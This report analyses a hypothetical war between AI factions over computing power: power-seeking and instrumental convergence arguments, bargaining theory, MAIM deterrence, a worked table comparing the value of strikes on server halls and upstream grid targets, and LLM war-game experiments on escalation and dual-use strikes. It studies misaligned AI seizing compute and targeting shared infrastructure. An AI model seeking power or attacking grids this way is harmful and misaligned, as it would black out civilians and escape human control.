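# Targeting of power grids, data centers and supply chains in conflicts between AI systems

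## The scenario and the infrastructure that people and AI share

A war over computing power is a hypothetical conflict in which AI systems with opposed goals try to weaken one another by destroying or cutting off the computers and electricity they run on. No such war has occurred. The closest real events are the attacks that governments made on data centers in 2026 while at war with other governments. A war between AI systems could also affect people who have no part in it, because data centers depend on the same power stations, lines, cables and factories as the towns around them.

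In this report, an AI faction is one or more AI systems that act together towards goals opposed to those of other AI systems. A faction could be thousands of copies of one model, or several different models. Compute means the chips that AI systems train and run on, and the machines built from those chips. Compute denial means reducing the compute a rival can use, by destroying it or by cutting off what it needs. An upstream target is something outside a data center that the data center depends on, such as a power station, a fuel supply or a chip factory. The scenario does not require AI systems to be conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that only a conscious AI could pose a threat, since developers already train systems towards complex strategic behavior, whether or not those systems are conscious.

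### Why a faction would value compute and energy

Compute and energy help with almost any goal, so an AI system might seek them whatever its designers built it to do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes this argument about systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would do for them. Suppose such a system pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. If more compute would advance that goal, and the system can recognize this, its plans will tend to include getting more compute. Carlsmith calls the general claim instrumental convergence.

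Extra compute lets an AI system run more copies of itself, run faster, or train new systems. Carlsmith's list of broadly useful resources includes energy and automated infrastructure, such as factories, vehicles and electrical grids. An AI system can more easily control machinery that runs without human labor than machinery that needs it. A faction that could use a grid has a reason to capture it intact as well as a reason to cut a rival off from it.

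Carlsmith cites an experiment as evidence that agents that want resources may also deny them to others. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock away the ramps, which were of no direct use to them but which the seekers could use to get past their defenses. Carlsmith concludes that competing agents have an incentive to control or remove whatever would help their opponents.

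The experiment is weak evidence for predictions about war. Carlsmith himself questions how much planning one can attribute to those agents. The hiders also lost very little by locking up a ramp, whereas a power station that supplies a rival may supply the attacker too.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false of real systems. He imagines an AI that runs a power grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should serve. That system does harm without trying to gain compute or resist correction. Training might produce many systems of this kind, since developers penalize any power-seeking they can see. Carlsmith lists this part of his case among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. He put the probability that humanity would be permanently disempowered by 2070 at about 5 percent in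 2021 and above 10 percent a year later, but that is a much broader event than a war between AI systems. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on misaligned power-seeking in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that it poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still quoted that judgment in 2026.

### What counts as conflict between AI systems

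Carlsmith expects power-seeking AI systems to compete with one another as well as with people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict, a form such competition might take, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' goals partly overlap and partly clash. An outcome is off the frontier if some other outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. For example, if two factions each run on half the output of one power plant and each disables the other's half, both end up without power. This is conflict under the definition because both would have been better off leaving the plant alone.

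The definition excludes agents whose goals are completely opposed, because one side's gain is always the other's loss and no change can benefit both. Hammond and colleagues think such cases are rare in practice. The factions in this scenario are therefore better seen as rivals that share some needs, most obviously for working power plants and chip factories, which makes a settlement conceivable.

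The definition's mildest cases include lawsuits and the exhaustion of a common resource. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which Piatti and others had 15 language models manage a shared fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 percent of cases. Models of that generation are a poor guide to present ones, but the test illustrates how AI agents could deprive people of a shared supply by using it up, without any attack. Compute denial is narrower because it is deliberate, but it need not involve explosives. One example in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is an AI system hacking another to limit its resources.

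*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that competition among several AIs would probably carry less risk of the complete extermination of humanity than the rule of a single dominant AI. Rival systems might cancel out one another's effects, and an AI might deal with its rivals before it turned on people, who are weaker. Even if this is right, a war between AIs that left most people alive could still black out their cities.

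### The supply chain of one data center

How much a war between AI systems would hurt bystanders depends on what infrastructure they share with those systems. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, puts data centers' global electricity consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. It projects about 950 in 2030, or around 3 percent of electricity demand, which would leave about 97 percent for other users. Some of the largest planned data centers would consume as much power as 5 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025).

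Data centers get about 30 percent of their electricity from coal, 27 percent from renewables, 26 percent from natural gas and 15 percent from nuclear power, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*. In the United States gas leads with over 40 percent, while in China coal provides nearly 70 percent. These shares count the electricity that physically reaches the servers, including power from the local grid, and ignore operators' contracts with particular wind or solar farms. A company can therefore contract for renewable power while its servers run on the same coal power as nearby homes. Data centers that run on gas power depend on the same fuel as households that heat and cook with gas and all other customers of gas-fired power stations. When the war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets, the cost of generating electricity rose in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity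 demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That cost falls on power systems that serve homes, factories and data centers.

Some developers in the United States are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by using on-site generation, which means power plants at a data center that supply it directly, whether or not it is also connected to the public grid. The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. If data centers consume 950 terawatt-hours a year, their average demand is about 108 gigawatts, so these plants could meet between a seventh and a quarter of it by running constantly at full capacity. In practice they would meet less, because reliable supply requires 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the demand it serves. Most operators still prefer the grid. These figures are relevant to separability, which is how far a data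 center could keep running, or be cut off, without affecting the supply of the people around it. Even data centers with their own gas turbines usually share a pipeline with other users, which limits their separability.

**Transmission line and substation.** High-voltage lines carry power to substations, where large, custom-built power transformers change the voltage for local use. Homes, hospitals, railways and water pumps depend on the same equipment as data centers. Data centers can also disturb the grid. Operators must match generation to demand from moment to moment, and a sudden drop in demand pushes voltage and frequency up. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* describes an equipment failure after which data centers took more than a gigawatt of demand off the grid and switched to backup power, though no outage followed. The North American Electric Reliability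 Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, has studied numerous such losses of demand since 2022. Planning studies had predicted none of them, according to NERC (2026). NERC's May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, asks grid companies to model and test computing loads, including those with generation on the same site. An attack on data centers alone could therefore disturb the power supply of people nearby.

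**Server hall.** The IEA estimates that by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Its load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. Some machines in a hall may not be doing AI work. In its alert, NERC tells planners to find out what each facility is for, and allows for buildings that combine AI training with cryptocurrency mining or traditional computing and storage. The civilians at this link are the customers, such as a hospital that stores its records there or a bank that processes its payments there.

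Each AI rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. The pumps and chillers that remove it need electricity, and the data centers in the E&E News account switched to backup power partly to protect this equipment. Many sites also cool by evaporating water, which may come from the same mains as the town's. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports growing public opposition to data centers over electricity prices and water.

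**Network.** Fiber-optic cables, on land and under the sea, connect a data center to its users and to other data centers. The same cables carry card payments and telephone calls, including calls to the emergency services. Telephone, power and payment networks also rely on satellite timing, the precise clock signal that GPS and similar systems broadcast. A data center that loses its connections can keep computing, but it cannot serve its users or work with machines elsewhere.

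**Chips.** AI accelerators are leading-edge chips, made with the newest processes. Phones and laptops also use leading-edge chips, but cars, medical devices and power equipment mostly use mature-node chips, which are made with older processes and often in other factories. Losing a leading-edge plant would therefore affect people less directly than losing a power station. The plant would also be slow to replace. Carlsmith notes that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Supply is tight even in peacetime, and the IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027.

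**Spare parts.** The IEA found that waiting times for transformers and cables doubled in three years, that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that buyers of gas turbines face delays of several years. Data centers are part of the cause, because their growth has put pressure on the supply of both high-voltage and low-voltage grid components, according to the IEA. A town that loses its transformer therefore has to wait for a replacement behind data center builders who have already placed orders.

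### The argument in four steps

The case that a war between AI factions would kill many people runs as follows.

1. AI factions with opposed goals fight instead of settling.
2. They fight by compute denial, rather than by persuasion, theft or the capture of one another's machines.
3. The denial falls on infrastructure that people share, because the factions strike upstream targets or because damage to data centers spreads.
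4. People die of the loss. The measure is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the same place and season.

Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

If each step has a probability of one half, the probability of the whole sequence is about 6 percent, and it rises to about 66 percent if each step has a probability of nine tenths. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. They show how far modest doubts about each step lower the total, and how little it helps to be sure of one step while the others remain uncertain. The sequence could fail at any of several ordinary points. Factions might divide the available compute, or one might disable its rival's software and leave the power on. An attack might hit a data center with its own generators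 and no neighbors, or power might return within an hour.

No AI factions have fought, so all the evidence is indirect, and the kind of evidence varies by step. For the first step, it comes from bargaining theory and from experiments in which language models direct simulated wars. Those experiments also bear on the second step, as does the record of what states have chosen to attack, provided that AI factions would choose targets for similar reasons. The third step concerns physical systems, and what fails together does not depend on who causes the damage, so the evidence includes operating records of grids and data centers, accidents at chip factories, broken cables and satellite failures. For the fourth step, epidemiologists have counted deaths during long power cuts, and some wars have included campaigns against power grids. The law of armed conflict is relevant to the second and third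 steps, but only to the extent that humans still influence what the factions attack.

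## Theory: whether a war over computing power would aim at its energy supply

A war over computing power would destroy some of it. If two AI factions could foresee how the war would end, both would do better to agree in advance to divide the computing power that way and keep the machines that the fighting would have destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats the failure to reach such agreements as the central puzzle about war between states. A large prize or the lack of any authority to stop a war may explain why a state would want to fight, but neither explains why the two sides fail to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

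### Why rivals might fight anyway

Suppose factions A and B dispute the output of a group of power plants, and count the whole output as 1. A would win a war with probability p, and A would lose a and B would lose b from the fighting itself, in the same units. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + b. The shares between those limits form the bargaining range. If p is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 from fighting, both prefer peace whenever A gets between 50 and 70 percent of the power. Fearon proves that such a range always exists if both sides would lose something from fighting and neither is risk-seeking. Larger losses widen the range, so the damage a war would do to shared infrastructure is a reason to expect a settlement.

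Private information can block the deal. Each side knows more than its rival about its own strength and willingness to fight, and each can gain by exaggerating them. Fearon models a case in which A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing B's costs of war. A higher demand brings A more if B accepts, but B will fight instead if its costs are low. When A's own costs are small enough, A's best demand carries some risk of war. Letting B announce its costs beforehand does not help in this model, since B would make whichever announcement brought the lowest demand, whatever its true costs. AI factions would have much private information, including how much compute they hold and how long it could run without the grid.

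A deal can also fail because neither side can bind itself to keep it, as when striking first gives a large advantage. Let f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, s be A's chance if B strikes first, and a and b be the two sides' losses from fighting. Peace is then stable only if A's share is above f − a and below s + b. If a and b are both 0.1, then f = 0.65 and s = 0.55 leave a range from 55 to 65 percent. With f = 0.75 and s = 0.45 there is no range, because any share large enough to keep A from attacking is too large to keep B from attacking. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused wars between states. He does not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the advantage of striking first. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other obstacles to a deal worse by narrowing the range. For AI factions, the size of the advantage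 would depend on how much of its compute a faction could lose in a single strike.

Shifts in power cause a similar problem. Suppose A has a 30 percent chance of winning now and will have a 60 percent chance from the next period on. Each period's output is worth 1, each later period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, and war costs B a full period's output. If B attacks now, it can expect to gain 6. If B keeps the peace, the most that A can offer is everything in the first period, after which A will use its new strength to take 70 percent of every later period. That is worth 3.7 to B, so B attacks. In Fearon's general form, B attacks if

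d × p₂ − p₁ > b × (1 − d)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances now and later, and d is the discount on the future. B does not need to believe that A will ever attack. It fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept once A had grown stronger. AI factions might face this problem often, since a faction that gains compute can use it to train more capable systems.

Compute and energy are also sources of strength, so a faction that gives some up to avoid war weakens itself in the next round of bargaining. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Fearon adds that this problem can cause war only if the smallest possible transfer greatly raises one side's chances of winning. Chips and megawatts come in small units, which should help AI factions trade them a little at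 a time, though a chip factory is harder to divide. A rising faction could also hand over some of its new compute to avoid an attack, as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains.

Some scholars also attribute wars to stakes that the two sides cannot divide. Fearon finds this less convincing because opponents can usually take turns, draw lots or offer something else in exchange. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Two rivals could draw lots for a holy site, for instance, but the loser would have no reason to respect the result. Electricity is easy to divide, so indivisible stakes are an unlikely cause of a war over it.

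### Whether capable AI systems would bargain

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Its definition of "costly conflict" is much the same as Hammond and colleagues' definition of "conflict".

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes, and then questions, the argument that AGIs could overcome the bargaining problem because they might be able to prove things to one another that governments cannot. Each could make a copy of itself for the other to inspect. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the copies could inspect one another and report back only what the bargain required. The two AGIs could commit to a treaty by building a successor system whose goal was to carry it out. In theory, agents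 that can disclose information on condition that the other side commits to a deal always have a peaceful outcome available.

Clifton gives three reasons why AI systems might still fight. Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and a faction that stops to do it might fall behind. Early systems might learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect one another. And a very complex system's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that use a lot of computing power. The first two reasons apply mainly to a period of rapid change, when several systems of similar strength exist. A war in that period could be worse for bystanders than a later one, because AI systems would probably still depend heavily on the public grid.

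Better commitments would not remove every cause of war. Two factions might each commit to a minimum demand before learning the other's, and the demands might be incompatible. Clifton compares this to the game of chicken, in which each driver expects the other to swerve. Factions could reduce the danger by agreeing on a fallback procedure for incompatible demands. However, a partial improvement in credibility might make matters worse, because a faction whose threats were more believable might make more of them.

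Some AI systems might not want to avoid conflict. An agent with spiteful preferences counts its rival's losses as gains, which offset some of its own losses from fighting. Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to be so spiteful that war brings it no net loss, but milder spite would also narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Developers could produce spite by accident if they selected systems for performance relative to opponents, because an agent can improve its relative score by harming the others.

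*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to war between humans and AGI, and predicts frequent information failures because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Two AI factions built on different designs might have the same trouble with each other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues against expecting war, because agents with clashing goals in the natural world usually end up cooperating, avoiding one another or ignoring one another. That is a fair reason not to assume war, but animals and people often learn such habits over many encounters, and Fearon points out that repetition does not help when the loser of the first encounter may not survive it.

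### What a strike is worth

If AI factions did fight, they would have many kinds of target to choose from. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, lists chip foundries, data centers, electric power generation or transmission, AI models and the people who build them among the possible targets of a preventive attack on AI development. His list appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Mueller writes about states and sets aside wars that AI systems start independently, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

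*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a similar set of choices with a diagram of causes and effects. In this model, a nation's AI capability depends on accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and a rival can try to reduce any of them. The model contains no quantities, so it cannot show which target a rival would choose, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea.

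Here, the gain from a strike means the share of the rival's compute that it removes, multiplied by the number of days until the rival restores it. The unit is a capacity-day, the amount the rival could compute in one day at full strength. The numbers below are invented.

| Strike | Share of compute lost | Days until restored | Gain in capacity-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hall | 10% | 300 | 30 |
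| Upstream target, quick repair | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| Upstream target, slow repair | 40% | 200 | 80 |
| Upstream target, slow repair, with on-site generation covering three quarters of the loss | 10% | 200 | 20 |

The best target depends on how long grid repairs take and how much backup power data centers have, both of which engineers can measure. An upstream strike that removes 40 percent of the rival's compute is better than the strike on the server hall only if it keeps that compute off for more than 75 days. If the outage lasts 200 days, the upstream target is still better as long as on-site generation covers less than five eighths of the loss.

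Upstream targets are attractive because one power station or substation may supply several data centers, and because long waits for transformers slow repairs. Weak defenses can matter more than either. Suppose an attack on the well-guarded server hall has a one in four chance of succeeding, and an attack upstream has a three in four chance. The expected gains are then 7.5 capacity-days for the hall and 15 for the upstream target, even with on-site generation. Mueller warns that an AI industry can be attacked at many points, and that protecting only some of them may achieve little because the attacker can choose the others. He also notes that some attacks on AI would be very cheap. An attacker might try those even with a small chance of success.

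The value of a target also depends on how long the factions expect the war to last. If they expect to settle it within ten days, only the compute lost in those ten days counts. Destroying the server hall then removes 1 capacity-day, while hitting the upstream target removes 4, even if repairs take only 20 days. But if batteries and stored fuel keep the data centers running for those ten days, the upstream strike removes no compute before the war ends. Destroying a chip factory has an even slower effect because existing machines keep running, so it would appeal only to a faction that expected a long war.

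A strike also gains nothing if it removes only what the rival has in surplus. Clancy and Naugle note that a nation with plenty of accelerators may be unable to use them for lack of electricity or water. A rival short of electricity would lose compute with every megawatt cut, but one with more power than its chips can use could lose the surplus without slowing down. An attacker would need to know which input was scarce, and the rival would have good reason to hide it.

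### Substitution

The calculation assumes that a rival waits for repairs. In past wars, countries that lost a supply usually found other ways to meet the need. The economist Mancur Olson studied how Britain fed itself during the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963). Britain imported much of its food, and its enemies hoped to defeat it by cutting off those imports. British farmers plowed up grassland to grow grain, millers made more flour from each ton of wheat, and the government moved labor and land from less urgent uses. Olson concluded that hardly any single good is essential, because people can usually get the result they need in another way at some extra cost.

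The American raids on the German town of Schweinfurt in 1943 are a well-known test of this idea. Plants around the town made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which nearly every vehicle, aircraft and gun needed. After the first raid, in August, local production fell to about a third of its earlier level. Yet the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined German records at the end of the war, found no evidence that the attacks on bearings had any measurable effect on essential war production. German manufacturers used up stocks, redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing and moved production elsewhere. The Americans lost so many bombers in the second raid, in October, that they did not return for four months. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later wrote that continued attacks would have brought arms production to a halt within months. If he was right, the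 raids failed partly because the pause gave manufacturers enough time to adapt.

Electricity is a more attractive target than ball bearings in that nobody can stockpile months of it, and no chip runs without it. But a data center can get power from another source, and a faction can move some of its computing to another region within hours if it has spare machines there. A faction that loses chips has fewer options. This favors strikes on the machines over strikes on their power supply, at least against a rival with spare capacity elsewhere.

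Substitution may also shift the loss to other people. In the cases that Olson studied, the government kept essential supplies going by taking resources from less essential uses. An AI faction that controlled the distribution of electricity, or influenced those who did, could likewise take power from homes and factories to keep its data centers running. Since data centers use only a small share of the world's electricity, a typical grid could lose most of its generation and still have enough for them, if the lines allowed it and the operators cut off everyone else. In that case, a strike on the energy supply would black out a city without reducing the rival's compute.

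### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using attacks on AI infrastructure as a deterrent concerns states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a great power would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, and would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger its survival. If each side knows this, the paper argues, neither will try to win outright. It calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument in reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

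Longterm Wiki describes a ladder of possible attacks, rising from espionage to physical strikes on data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions cyberattacks on nearby power plants as an intermediate step. It also recommends building AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. The distance would protect people from explosions, but it would do little for a town hundreds of miles away that used the same power plant.

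Critics question whether the threat would deter anyone. Longterm Wiki lists objections from RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, including the lack of clear red lines and the danger of escalation. Deterrence also requires a state to see how close its rival is to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. A state may miss the signs and strike too late, or misread them and strike for no reason. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. It also predicts that the uncertainty will encourage miscalculation.

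Analysts also disagree about how much a state would gain by winning the race. According to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, one premise of MAIM is that superintelligence leads to world domination. Fearon disputes this kind of claim in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the states that have them, because even a much stronger opponent could not safely invade. If leaders believed him, they would have less reason to sabotage a rival's AI. Mueller, in the same collection, cautions that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

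Defenders of MAIM say that it describes a situation that already exists. Iran's attacks on two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 partly support this claim. But Iran was already at war, so the attacks are poor evidence that states will strike to prevent a rival from reaching superintelligence.

Deterrence would probably be less stable between AI factions than between states. A faction that lost most of its compute might have little left to retaliate with, whereas a state that lost its data centers would still have its armed forces. Each faction would therefore have a reason to strike first and hard, which shrinks or eliminates Fearon's bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides prefer to war. A faction could reduce the danger by keeping copies of itself in many places, with enough compute to run them, because its rival would then gain less from a surprise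 attack.

Some alternatives to MAIM work in the same way. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. Mueller lists redundancy and the ability to rebuild among the defenses that could deter an attack. He adds that a country pays for them in advance and that they may slow its own AI development. In the table above, on-site generation cuts the gain from an upstream strike from 80 capacity-days to 20. It would also give an attacker less reason to black out the surrounding region.

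### Whether a faction would spare a grid it needs

A faction that shares a grid with its rival has a reason not to attack that grid. Suppose each draws 40 percent of its compute from the shared grid, neither has on-site generation, and a strike would shut the grid down for 200 days. Each would lose the equivalent of 80 days of its full computing capacity. The attacker would lose heavily without becoming stronger relative to its rival, so restraint makes sense even for a faction that cares only about relative power.

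The calculation changes if only the attacker has on-site generation, and it covers three quarters of the attacker's loss. The attacker loses 20 capacity-days while its rival loses 80. During the outage, the attacker runs at 90 percent of capacity and the rival at 60 percent, so if they had equal compute before, the attacker now has 50 percent more. On-site generation therefore has opposite effects on the risk to people who share the grid. It makes a faction less worth attacking through the grid, but more willing to attack the grid itself. If only one side has it, the second effect could be larger.

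Restraint also depends on whether a faction expects to need the grid later. A faction that plans to use the grid for years has much to lose by damaging it, because the damage would remain even if it won quickly. In the example, a faction without on-site generation that won after 30 days would still face 170 days with 40 percent of its compute switched off, a loss of 68 capacity-days. A faction that expects its rival to destroy it or take control of the grid soon does not have this reason to hold back. Fearon's declining power is in a similar position, since it expects worse terms if it waits. Losing factions may therefore be the most likely to attack shared infrastructure.

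A faction may also want its rival to keep operating. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies lead in AI and then copy their results, which would make espionage more useful to it than sabotage. An AI faction that could steal a rival's models would have a similar reason to leave the rival's data centers running. It would lose that reason if the rival learned to protect its models or if the faction caught up.

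Shared dependence on a grid offers less protection if an attacker can confine the damage. Two factions may use different parts of the same national grid, and one might think it could black out the other's region without affecting its own. It might be wrong, because grid disturbances are hard to predict. The losses of data center demand that NERC studied are an example. This uncertainty would deter a cautious faction from striking, but an overconfident one might cause a blackout it did not intend.

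A faction may spare the power grid because it needs the people who use it. As long as humans repair power lines, deliver fuel and build chips, a long blackout would also deprive the attacker of their work. This is probably the strongest reason to expect restraint from early AI factions. It would weaken as machines took over those jobs, and even before then it would not protect people whose work the faction did not need.

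## Experiments: what AI models attack in simulated wars

Theory gives reasons why an AI faction might attack or spare a shared grid, but it cannot show how real AI systems would behave. The closest experiments put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis or at war. Most measure escalation, or how far a model moves from diplomacy towards violence. Fewer let the model choose what to attack, but those matter more here because a model can escalate a war without attacking a power station.

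### Early war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran 150 simulations with five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a copy could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

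The researchers scored every action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. When the simulation began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, while GPT-4 used no violence. All the models built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed and gained political stability in the game by doing so.

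Nuclear strikes made up about 7 percent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, and no more than about 0.2 percent of any other model's. Safety training therefore seems to have made a large difference. This matters for a scenario where AI systems no longer act as their developers intended.

These models are several generations old, and the only targets they could choose were whole countries. A model could order a cyberattack on another nation but could not aim it at a power plant or a hospital. The results are therefore evidence about whether models are willing to fight, but not about whether they would target shared infrastructure. Willingness to fight is the first step in the argument that a war between AI factions would kill many people.

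### Strikes on dual-use targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the same design to study targeting, with 30 simulations for each of three models. In each simulation, copies of one model led six countries for 14 turns, starting just after one country had launched a surprise attack on its neighbor. Each copy took three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a residential district, and five on dual-use targets, which serve both armed forces and civilians. The dual-use targets were an electric power facility, a telecommunications hub, a bridge, a port and a railway station. The models were told that the power strike would cause outages and affect nearby bases.

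| Model | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 17.43 | 3.47 | about two thirds |
| GPT-4o | 16.83 | 1.50 | about one third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.90 | about one sixth |

The differences between models in strikes on dual-use targets are small enough to be due to chance. Strikes on civilian targets varied more, and Llama 3.1 made significantly more of them than Gemini 2.5.

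Six countries each taking three actions per turn for 14 turns make 252 choices. If they chose at random, about 42 would be dual-use strikes and another 42 civilian strikes. The models made fewer of both, but they avoided hospitals and homes much more than bridges and power stations. The comparison is rough, and random choice is a low standard because several countries were not at war when the simulation began and had little reason to strike anything.

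Drinkall's experiment is the most direct experimental evidence on whether AI systems would attack infrastructure that people share. All three models regularly chose such targets when the list of options included them. The dual-use rate combines attacks on power facilities with attacks on bridges, ports, railway stations and telecommunications, so it does not measure how often the models attacked electricity. Drinkall also acknowledges that the list may have encouraged aggression because half of its options were strikes, and he had no human players for comparison.

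Drinkall also ran the same scenario for three regions, changing only the region's name. Gemini 2.5 made 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. If a place name can change a model's targeting that much, the exact rates are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real conflict.

Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths that each type of strike might cause, using three past attacks on similar targets. He assigned 10 deaths to a strike on a power facility, 30 to a railway station and 210 to a hospital. The average estimate for the models' dual-use and civilian strikes rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The models were moving towards deadlier targets, since more strikes on power facilities, at 10 deaths each, could not have raised the average to that level. The average share of simulations with a civilian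 strike on any given turn rose from 2.5 percent in the first four turns to 25.3 percent in the last five.

The figure of 10 deaths includes only those reported in the attacks themselves. It therefore leaves out most of the harm that a war over energy might do, including later deaths from a lack of heating, clean water or working medical equipment. By this measure, a strike that blacks out a city can look less harmful than one on a railway station.

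In a related test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine newer models 136 situations drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Some involved dual-use infrastructure, and others involved human shields or cultural sites. The models proposed a course of action for each situation, and three AI judges checked it against criteria written by military lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of armed conflict 92 percent of the time, while Llama 3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did so 31 percent of the time. Models that recognized more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to recognize the limits rather than choosing to ignore them.

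The compliance score combines all the legal problems, so a high score does not show that a model would spare a power station. The three judges were also among the nine models tested, so small differences in the scores are hard to trust.

In *WARBENCH*, Li and colleagues compressed the three smallest models to reduce their memory use. At the strongest compression, Llama 3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. An AI faction that lost much of its compute might have to rely on smaller or compressed models, which could be less careful about what they attacked. This is speculative, because Li and colleagues did not compress the large models, which may lose less compliance when compressed.

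### Nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how far models escalate against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. None was an attack on power or energy supplies, so the games provide evidence only about escalation.

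In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the game escalated to all-out war as a simulated accident.

The rules probably contributed to the lack of concessions, because a side gained territory by acting more aggressively than its opponent, and every gain for one side was a loss for the other. AI factions that needed the same power plants and chip factories would have more to gain from a settlement. Payne's results are a warning that models can fail to back down, but they do not show that AI factions would reject a deal that benefited both.

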